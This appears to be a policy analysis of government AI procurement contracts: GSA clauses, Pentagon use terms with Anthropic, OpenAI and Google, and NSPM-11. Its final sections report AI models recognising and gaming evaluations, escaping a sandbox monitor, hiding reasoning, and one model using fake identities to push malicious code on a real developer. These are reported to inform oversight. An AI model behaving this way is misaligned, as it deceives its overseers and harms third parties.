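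Tillipman responded to the change with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that GSA could do only so much while the president's order remained in force, but that the revision reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Contractors must still supply documents on request about their testing for "unbiased AI principles", although the revised clause no longer lists those principles. The government may also still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

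Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said people could understand "ideological content" in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought officials could still use the accuracy duty to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts. The right to suspend a model may serve that purpose better than the accuracy duty, because officials would not have to show that the vendor had broken any duty. However, an agency that dislikes a model's political slant can already end most contracts for convenience, so the clause adds only modestly to that power.

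### Oversight terms in the final clause

**Human intervention and traceability.** The model must give the government "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability in the use the contract covers, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. For the benefits assistant, this might mean a caseworker can stop an answer before a claimant sees it and later find out which documents the assistant relied on. The term applies to the delivered system. The "commercially reasonable" limit, which was not in the March draft, makes it easier for a contractor to object to an expensive control that no other customer wants.

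**Summaries of recorded steps.** Some systems work through intermediate steps, such as searching a database, reasoning about the results and calling another program. The system must summarize the steps it records and make the summary available on screen, if it has a user interface, and through a documented connection that the agency's own software can use. The agency must also be able to obtain an audit trail.

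This term also governs the delivered system, and it is weaker than in the March draft. That draft would have required an explanation of why the system sent a query to one model rather than another, and links to and excerpts from every source it used. The final clause covers only steps that the system records and does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An agency that wants detailed records should therefore specify in its own order what the system must record.

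**Notice of material changes.** A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a model. If a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, the contractor must report this within five business days and must make its best efforts to provide access to the replacement. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives these deadlines and notes separate rules for emergency changes. The contractor has a different deadline of seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased, less accurate or less restricted by safety guardrails.

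This term bears more directly on the developer's safety practice than any other oversight term. Through it, an agency can learn that a developer has loosened a safeguard, even if the developer did so for every customer. But the term requires only notice and gives the agency no veto. The notice may also come late. In both drafts, the seven days for giving notice began when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause counts the same way, the agency might not hear until March 27 about a filter that the developer loosened on March 1 and the integrator noticed on March 20. The 30 days' advance notice of a new model is more useful because it gives the agency time to run its own tests before the switch.

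Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it. They must also report any security incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until they resolve it, and keep the evidence for 90 days.

The incident term mainly governs data. If the benefits assistant sent one claimant's medical records to another, the contractor would have to report it. If the assistant gave a claimant dangerous advice without exposing or corrupting any records, the contractor might not have to. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had noticed this problem in the June draft, which took its definition of an incident from a general cybersecurity law. Although the Coalition wanted less paperwork, it asked GSA to create a separate category for AI incidents with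 its own criteria. This category could have covered dangerous behaviour as well as leaks, and would have helped the government understand how models fail.

The government has **the right to test** the model, using automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The March draft specified that these assessments covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and that the government could keep its test questions and methods secret. So this term, too, concerns the delivered system. The government can find that a model fails a safety test, but the term does not entitle officials to watch a developer train its next model, interview its safety staff or examine an unreleased version.

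Both drafts let the government suspend use of a system until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. Will reports that the final clause allows suspension "at any time", so GSA strengthened its own position here. An agency that sees an alarming test result can stop using the model before investigating. The power covers only the government's use of the delivered system. It does not require a developer to change its training, though a developer might do so to win back an agency that had suspended use.

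The clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy. Another term bars contractors from training or improving models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. Neither term requires a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model's weights from theft or keep a safety team, all important parts of a developer's wider safety practice.

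### Objections and GSA's changes

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, while most other published criticism concerned particular terms.

Suppliers most often complained that the draft made them responsible for things they could not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that most contractors use or integrate somebody else's model. Major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and do not sign a separate statement of compliance for each customer. An integrator might therefore have had to promise that a developer would give notice of changes, explain the model's logic or prevent its staff from reading government data, without being able to make the developer do so.

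GSA softened the duties. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but it now need only use "best efforts" when it vets its AI subcontractors. It can rely partly on their existing security certificates and audit reports, as the Coalition had asked. It must report only material violations, whereas the June draft required it to report any known departure from the clause.

These changes are fair to integrators, but they do not give the government more influence over developers. The Coalition also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading AI companies and publish a list of those that agreed, for contractors to choose from. That might have given the government more influence, because GSA buys for the whole government and should have far more bargaining power than a small integrator. GSA could also negotiate safety terms that no single contractor could obtain.

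Suppliers also feared losing their intellectual property. The June draft gave the government ownership of a model's outputs, even those that drew on a contractor's own material, and automatically transferred to the government any improvements derived from government data. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower licence but urged GSA to cut back the ownership terms. The final clause confirms that contractors keep their existing technology and exempts "general capability gains" that contain and reveal no government data. This may slightly benefit safety. The Coalition had warned that a contractor that found a defect during government work might be unable to use what it learned to fix the product for everyone else.

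Limits on who may see government data can weaken part of a developer's safety stack, the set of technical safeguards around its model. Developers often detect misuse by having staff review suspicious conversations, but the March draft allowed human review only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. In its comments on the June draft, the Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether contractors could still review data for safety and to prevent abuse. The final clause allows access for security, maintenance and technical support, but only to the extent necessary to perform the contract. This wording may not cover checks on whether officials are misusing the model.

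Tillipman addressed information that reveals how the government works even when it includes no official document. A sudden rise in questions about one country's banks, for example, might reveal that an agency was preparing sanctions. At a public session in July, she proposed a test based on whether a record exists because of government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this. GSA's new definition of "government usage context" closely resembles her test.

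GSA kept several provisions despite objections. The clause overrides commercial agreements, which Mondaq expects will continue to concern suppliers. When a contract ends, contractors must permanently delete government data and custom models, including backups, although the Coalition had called this impracticable for cloud systems that keep copies for a fixed period. Contractors must also let agencies export agency data in standard formats. This gives agencies some leverage, because a threat to change suppliers is more credible when an agency can take its records with it.

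Outside experts generally saw the final clause as an improvement. Anex-Ries called it a stronger foundation for protecting government data. But the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said some terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

### The EU and Australian model clauses

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement deal more directly with how a supplier builds a system. They grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithms. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The full version follows the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act classifies systems that help decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. Public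 bodies can use, adapt or ignore the clauses.

Under the high-risk version, the supplier must have a risk management system in place before delivery. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test whether its measures work. It must also manage the quality of the data it used to train and test the AI system, including by checking for bias. The AI system must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee and interrupt it. The public body can demand information and have the supplier's compliance audited, and the supplier must help explain how the system contributed to a decision about an individual. The rest of the contract covers payment, liability and most other commercial matters.

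Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology, also published model AI clauses for agencies to adapt. The 2025 version distinguishes suppliers that use AI while providing another service from those that provide an AI system. A consultant who wants to draft a report with a chatbot, for example, needs the agency's permission and must keep records of how they used AI. The terms for AI systems cover risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The clauses also restrict what suppliers may do with the agency's data. Agencies choose the terms that suit each purchase, so their protection depends partly on how well they understand the risks.

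All three sets of clauses protect the buyer's data, require some kind of record and provide for human oversight of the AI. GSA's contracting officers must include the US clause whenever a purchase meets its conditions, while the European and Australian clauses are optional. The AI Act places many of the same duties on suppliers of high-risk systems by law, on its own timetable, so it matters less that the European clauses are optional.

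A consultant's private use of a chatbot falls largely outside GSA's final clause but is one of the main subjects of the Australian terms.

The GSA and European clauses differ most in how much of an AI system's development they cover. GSA's data terms protect what the government puts into a model and gets out of it, while the European terms also cover the data the supplier used to build the system. GSA's right to test applies to the finished product, while the European clauses require the supplier to manage risks before delivery. But the European duties concern the particular system a public body buys. If that system contains another company's general-purpose model, the supplier may have as much trouble as an American integrator finding out how the developer trained the model.

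## Who decides which uses are allowed?

Civilian agencies can still accept a provider's usage policy, because GSA dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence from its standard clause. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memorandum, by contrast, Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

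An "any lawful use" term removes restrictions that a provider has added to those in the law, but it does not make any illegal use legal. Suppose a provider's usage policy prohibits tracking people who are not suspected of a crime. The term allows the government to track them despite the policy, unless the law also prohibits it.

Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. A model trained to refuse a request will still refuse it after the matching restriction is deleted from the contract. GSA's March draft addressed this by exempting providers from retraining their models, but Hegseth's memorandum does not exempt them.

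The department does not appear to have published a standard clause since then. The terms that have become public differ considerably between companies.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company would not accept two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that its contracts with the department had never included either. According to Fortune (2026), the company restricted these uses in its contract terms and through safeguards built into Claude.

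Both exceptions are fairly narrow. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. He does not object to partly autonomous weapons, and he thinks fully autonomous ones may eventually be critical to national defence. This definition would allow Claude to suggest targets for a person to approve. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was doing so in the US campaign in Iran.

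The exact contract wording is not public, but both exceptions would need interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether an analyst who searches the phone records of 50,000 Americans is conducting "mass" surveillance. Tillipman reports that Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions and the power to enforce them itself, so the company would often have been the first to decide such questions.

The exceptions would also have continued to apply if the law changed. For example, if Congress had authorised a new surveillance programme, the contract would still have barred the use of Claude in it until the contract ended or both sides agreed to amend it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon offered new wording in February, but Anthropic said the wording made "virtually no progress" on either exception. The talks failed, and the Pentagon then excluded Anthropic from its supply chain.

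### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. It published several paragraphs of the contract, but not the whole text, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The published paragraphs allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's AI for "all lawful purposes" and deal separately with weapons, surveillance and domestic policing.

OpenAI's weapons term prohibits the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, does not plainly require a person to approve each strike. According to the Department of Defense, the directive is meant to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer could argue that choosing the area and the type of target in advance meets that standard. If that argument is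 right, the term would not stop the AI from choosing individual targets within the area.

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this deal because they run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. This is a good reason to doubt that an OpenAI model will control a drone that has lost its connection, but it gives less assurance that a cloud model won't select targets and send them to a connected weapon. OpenAI also relies on its safety stack and on security-cleared staff who work with the military.

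The original surveillance term prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing legal authorities. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on March 2. Under the first, the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through personal data bought from companies.

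OpenAI adds that the Pentagon agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion could be easier to check than a limit on surveillance, because a provider can usually identify a customer more easily than the customer's purpose. But the published contract wording does not include the exclusion, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe it was in the contract. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asks whether an intelligence agency could have another military office run the queries for it.

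### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

The word "intentionally" matters because the government often gathers information about Americans while looking for something else. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military obtained sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to watch any of them.

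Suppose an analyst asks an OpenAI model to find everyone in that data who met a foreign suspect, and the results include 200 Americans. On a narrow reading of "intentionally", the Americans were incidental because the analyst was looking for the suspect's contacts. On a wider reading, the analyst intended the result because they knew Americans would appear. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results like these or requires special handling whenever they appear.

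The word "surveillance" is also a problem because, as Laperruque explains, the government has long applied it only to collecting information, not to searching information it already holds. OpenAI's second new sentence helps because it expressly mentions the "use" of purchased data. But it still applies only to deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published text defines none of these words, so a single question about where one person was last Tuesday might not count as tracking.

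The first new sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by several examples. This could mean that the parties prohibit domestic surveillance and that the laws support the prohibition. It could also mean that they prohibit only the surveillance those laws prohibit, which would add nothing to a contract that already limits the Pentagon to lawful purposes. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because the agreement's structure leaves interpretation to the government.

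The second sentence is the best argument against that reading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that several legal experts believe current law lets the government buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI. If the amendment prohibited only unlawful surveillance, its reference to purchased data would add very little, and courts generally try to avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. The amendment is therefore probably a real improvement, though the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap in it.

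A court might never have to choose between these readings. The government interprets the terms first, because its officials decide what to ask the model. Tillipman expects any formal dispute to come afterwards and take months or years. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but the surveillance would already have happened by then.

### Dated references to laws and directives

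OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the contract's limits would remain if the government later relaxed those rules. If this is right, the contract has one of the main advantages Anthropic wanted.

The published wording only partly supports the claim. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing AI before the military deploys it in autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and department policy without giving a date. If the Pentagon replaced the directive with a looser one, OpenAI could argue that the old testing rules still applied, but it would be harder to argue the same for the old rules on human control.

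The surveillance terms cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Congress has amended both laws many times, and the years identify the laws without showing which version the parties meant. Another part of the contract may freeze all these rules more clearly, but as Tillipman points out, outsiders cannot judge how the freeze works without the full agreement.

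Even if a law's text were frozen, the government could still change its interpretation of it. For a decade, the government used FISA's business records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, although few readers would have guessed that the provision allowed this. Laperruque adds that the executive branch has never published its legal argument that its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. No independent court has ruled on those purchases either. A provider that agrees to follow the law may therefore be agreeing to follow a government interpretation that it has never seen.

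### Google's reported terms

Google extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified work in April 2026. Most of what the public knows about the wording comes from one anonymous source cited by The Information, a technology news site. Google had not confirmed the terms when the story appeared, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes. A Pentagon official later confirmed that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

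The reported text allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the two parties do not intend the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the AI "should not be used for" these purposes. According to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, autonomous weapons here include target selection.

Adding target selection to a binding prohibition would be useful, because the prohibition would then cover a cloud model that chooses targets for a connected weapon. However, Bullock argues that the words "should not be used for" have no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. In his view, the phrase means that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead with them without breaking the contract.

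The condition about human oversight weakens the sentence further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, observes that "appropriate" oversight need not mean that a person stands between identifying a target and firing. The condition seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans when a suitable official supervises it.

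Google also reportedly agreed that the contract gives it no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Because this covers only lawful decisions, Google could still object to an illegal operation. But officials would normally have decided that the operation was lawful before Google heard about it, and Google might never hear about it.

Another term requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock interprets this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use. The term may matter more than the missing veto, because a company without a veto could still sell a model that refuses certain requests. However, the report mentions settings and filters, and does not show that Google must retrain Gemini to remove refusals it learned in training.

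| Subject | Anthropic's requested terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance | Prohibits intentional surveillance, including through purchased data | Discourages mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits fully autonomous weapons | Prohibits independent direction of weapons where other rules require human control | Discourages them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
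| Who interprets the limits first | Anthropic, if it had obtained the enforcement power it wanted | The government | The government |
| If the law becomes looser | The limits stay | OpenAI says the limits stay, but the published text only partly supports this | The government gains the new freedom |
| Technical safeguards | Anthropic keeps them for the two exceptions | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google helps adjust them on request |

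Bullock cautions that OpenAI released a smaller portion of its contract and that the unpublished parts might undermine its assurances. But based on the available wording, Google has clearly given the government more freedom than OpenAI. Nolan reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have also accepted "any lawful" terms for classified use.

### The government's case

Military decisions should rest with people the public can hold to account. The president answers to voters, and commanders answer to the president, Congress and the courts. A technology company's executives answer mainly to its owners. A supplier that can block a lawful operation can overrule an elected government, and voters cannot remove it. People who like Anthropic's two exceptions might see the strength of this argument if they imagine a supplier refusing to let its model help defend a particular ally.

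The government also needs to know that its tools will work. A commander who has planned a rescue around an AI system cannot stop halfway to argue with the vendor over usage policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering military operations. If each supplier set different limits, staff would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

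Parnell also said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A ban on two things the department does not plan to do should not disrupt many missions, and Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon's position is still coherent, because its main objection was to a private company having the final say, including the power to decide that an ordinary intelligence project counted as mass surveillance.

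Laperruque argues, less charitably, that if the Pentagon rejects a ban on mass domestic surveillance and insists on being allowed every lawful use, it must think some mass domestic surveillance is lawful.

The argument that governments should decide because they are accountable is weakest where the law is secret. Voters cannot punish a government for a programme they do not know about, and courts cannot correct a legal opinion that nobody brings before them. In those cases, a supplier's refusal to allow a use may be one of the few outside checks, although one company's values are a poor basis for oversight.

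### The providers' case

A developer knows things about its model that a customer does not. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher made a similar point to Nolan about general-purpose models, which developers have not specifically trained or tested for weapons or surveillance.

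Providers also argue that the law has fallen behind the technology. An intelligence agency can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. When people had to sort through these records by hand, the labor involved limited how many lives an agency could examine. A capable model can combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone, and do so for millions of people. The same rules now permit far more intrusive surveillance than lawmakers probably had in mind.

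Sellers also routinely limit how their products are used. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that many commercial AI providers do so through their standard terms. Such a limit is a condition of sale, and a customer that dislikes it can buy from someone else. Amodei accepted this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it was free to choose suppliers that better matched its vision. This reply works well when several companies sell models of similar quality. If one company's model were far better than the others, its conditions of sale would come closer to the veto that the Pentagon fears.

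The providers' argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and the developer has much of the evidence. A contract could settle that question without giving anyone a permanent veto, for example by excluding autonomous weapons until the system passes an agreed test. How far a government may watch its own citizens is a political question, on which a developer has no special authority. The developer can still refuse to take part, as any seller can, but its refusal won't protect citizens if a rival accepts the work.

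Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because procurement law was never meant to. That is right in principle, but agencies are signing contracts in the meantime, and the government decides by default whatever those contracts leave open.

### What NSPM-11 adds

President Trump strengthened the government's position on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

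The January instruction concerned which uses companies permit, but a company could sign an "any lawful use" contract and still be able to switch the model off from its own data centre. NSPM-11 tells agencies to remove that ability, or at least to make its use depend on government approval, though the grammar leaves some doubt about which. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reads the approval condition as covering both disabling and modifying a model. Under a stricter reading, the condition covers only modifications, and no company may have the ability to disable a system at all.

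On either reading, the policy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's arrangement. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and updates the software that blocks forbidden requests, and an update that makes the model refuse more requests could count as degrading it. Anthropic's two exceptions would probably also conflict with the policy if safeguards inside Claude enforced them, because those safeguards would prevent certain uses.

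Part of this policy protects safety. GSA's clause gives agencies notice when a provider changes its model but no power to stop the change. An approval rule would give the military time to test a new version before anyone relied on it, and would prevent a provider from weakening a safeguard without permission. It could also delay an urgent repair, such as a fix for a model that was leaking secrets, so a contract would need an exception for emergencies.

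The memorandum also tells agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, as far as the law permits. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, so a developer could lose its military business even if it sold its model only through an integrator. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

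The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern of conduct, and the conduct need not break any contract. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the provision as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal would presumably not count as a pattern, but a company that asked for the same exception in every negotiation might be at risk. The waivers suggest that officials expect some of these companies to be hard to replace.

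NSPM-11 also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, and requires agencies to test AI systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The surveillance ban adds little for anyone worried about lawful surveillance, which the government remains free to conduct.

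### What followed from the memorandum

NSPM-11 instructs agencies and does not bind companies directly. Agencies have to turn its policies into contract terms, which Crowell & Moring expects them to do. The Pentagon's October templates on "unbiased" AI, which carry out a separate order, let officials require a vendor's acceptable use policy and ask about its safeguards, MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon will therefore often know a provider's rules, even where an "any lawful use" term overrides them.

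The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as the policy that governs the testing and deployment of autonomous weapons. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for clearer definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. Its publication will be the first real test of OpenAI's dated reference to the directive. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same period, so some of its effects on contracts may never become public.

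Outside the executive branch, a federal appeals court has backed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Congress could change which uses are allowed for every supplier at once, because the uses covered by an "any lawful use" term narrow or widen with the law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer abandon the standard by rewriting its own directive.

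The word "appropriate" would be as vague in a statute as it is in Google's contract. Laperruque describes operators of an Israeli targeting system called Lavender who spent less than a minute on each target the AI proposed and saw themselves as a stamp of approval. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that a person has at least a few seconds to think before an AI weapon acts. A court could measure five seconds, though that is not long to decide whether to kill someone.

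## How can each side check and enforce the terms?

A contractual limit has little effect unless one side can tell when the other has crossed it and can respond. A government needs to know how a model behaves outside a demonstration and how its developer works. A provider that restricts military uses has to find out what officials are doing with its model, though much of that work is secret.

### What a government can learn about a provider

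People can audit an AI system before deployment, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses this division and draws on 25 expert interviews. A contract can provide for all three. Our benefits agency could test its assistant before paying, read its logs while claimants use it and demand a report when something goes wrong.

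An agency that runs its own tests doesn't have to take the provider's word for the results, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI, a British government body, examines frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

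A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model, in which reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed.

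Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked at similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were meant to resist malicious instructions, presumably because a warning can look like such an instruction. The researchers caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

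*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when one line was added to the prompt telling the model it was in a benchmark. This result is tentative and comes from a single test environment, but the pattern should worry a buyer because the model behaved better when told it was being tested.

If an AI system recognises tests, an agency's trials could reveal much less about whether it meets the contract's terms. Suppose, in the worst case, that the benefits assistant recognised 96% of an agency's 1,000 trials as tests and leaked no records in any trial. Only 40 trials would then show how it treats real claimants. Those 40 could not rule out a leak rate of about 7%, whereas 1,000 informative trials without a leak would rule out anything above 0.3%. Running more trials of the same kind would add little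 information for the money spent.

The White House requires civilian agencies to keep test questions secret from the vendor, but the model may still recognize the test because a claimant's story looks invented. An agency could build its tests from real queries with the names removed. OpenAI does something similar, but its *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in the simulated parts of a replayed task can still reveal the test. It also reports that, in the study of warnings, models that scored higher in the test generally did better in real use. A test may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between bidders even when the exact failure rate it gives is unreliable.

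Agencies should be slow to accept a provider's argument that its model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the exercise. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

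### Logs, incident reports and outside auditors

Logs can reveal more than a security alert does, as the original incident shows. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models' hacking skills with internet access switched on and the providers' filters switched off. A security alert showed that a test machine was connecting through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. Its investigators then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had created fake identities and pressed a real software developer to accept malicious code, which the developer refused.

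AISI next searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, which it could do because it had kept them. An agency that relies on its provider to store logs needs a contract term that specifies how long the provider must keep them and in what detail.

Logs are less useful when they leave out the reasons for an action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in a separate AISI study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked about it, and reading their visible reasoning was also unreliable. Models may also write down less of their reasoning in future. AISI's December findings include an estimate that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student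 about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. GSA's clause gives agencies a summary of the steps a system records, so the summary will omit any step the model never writes down.

A monitor that checks only a model's actions will also miss some of them. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a model can reach), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

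Incident reports interpret the events recorded in logs, and the interpretation depends on who writes the report. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's independent investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of situation, but that the two organisations disagreed about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The cause matters a great deal to an agency deciding whether to use the newer model. If the agency received only the provider's report, it might not learn of the disagreement.

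Tests, logs and incident reports all concern what a model does. To learn how a developer makes safety decisions, a government needs someone inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine training processes, governance records and the way a company divides its computing power, and that they interview staff. They define four levels of assurance:

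- At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system.
- At the second, they see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

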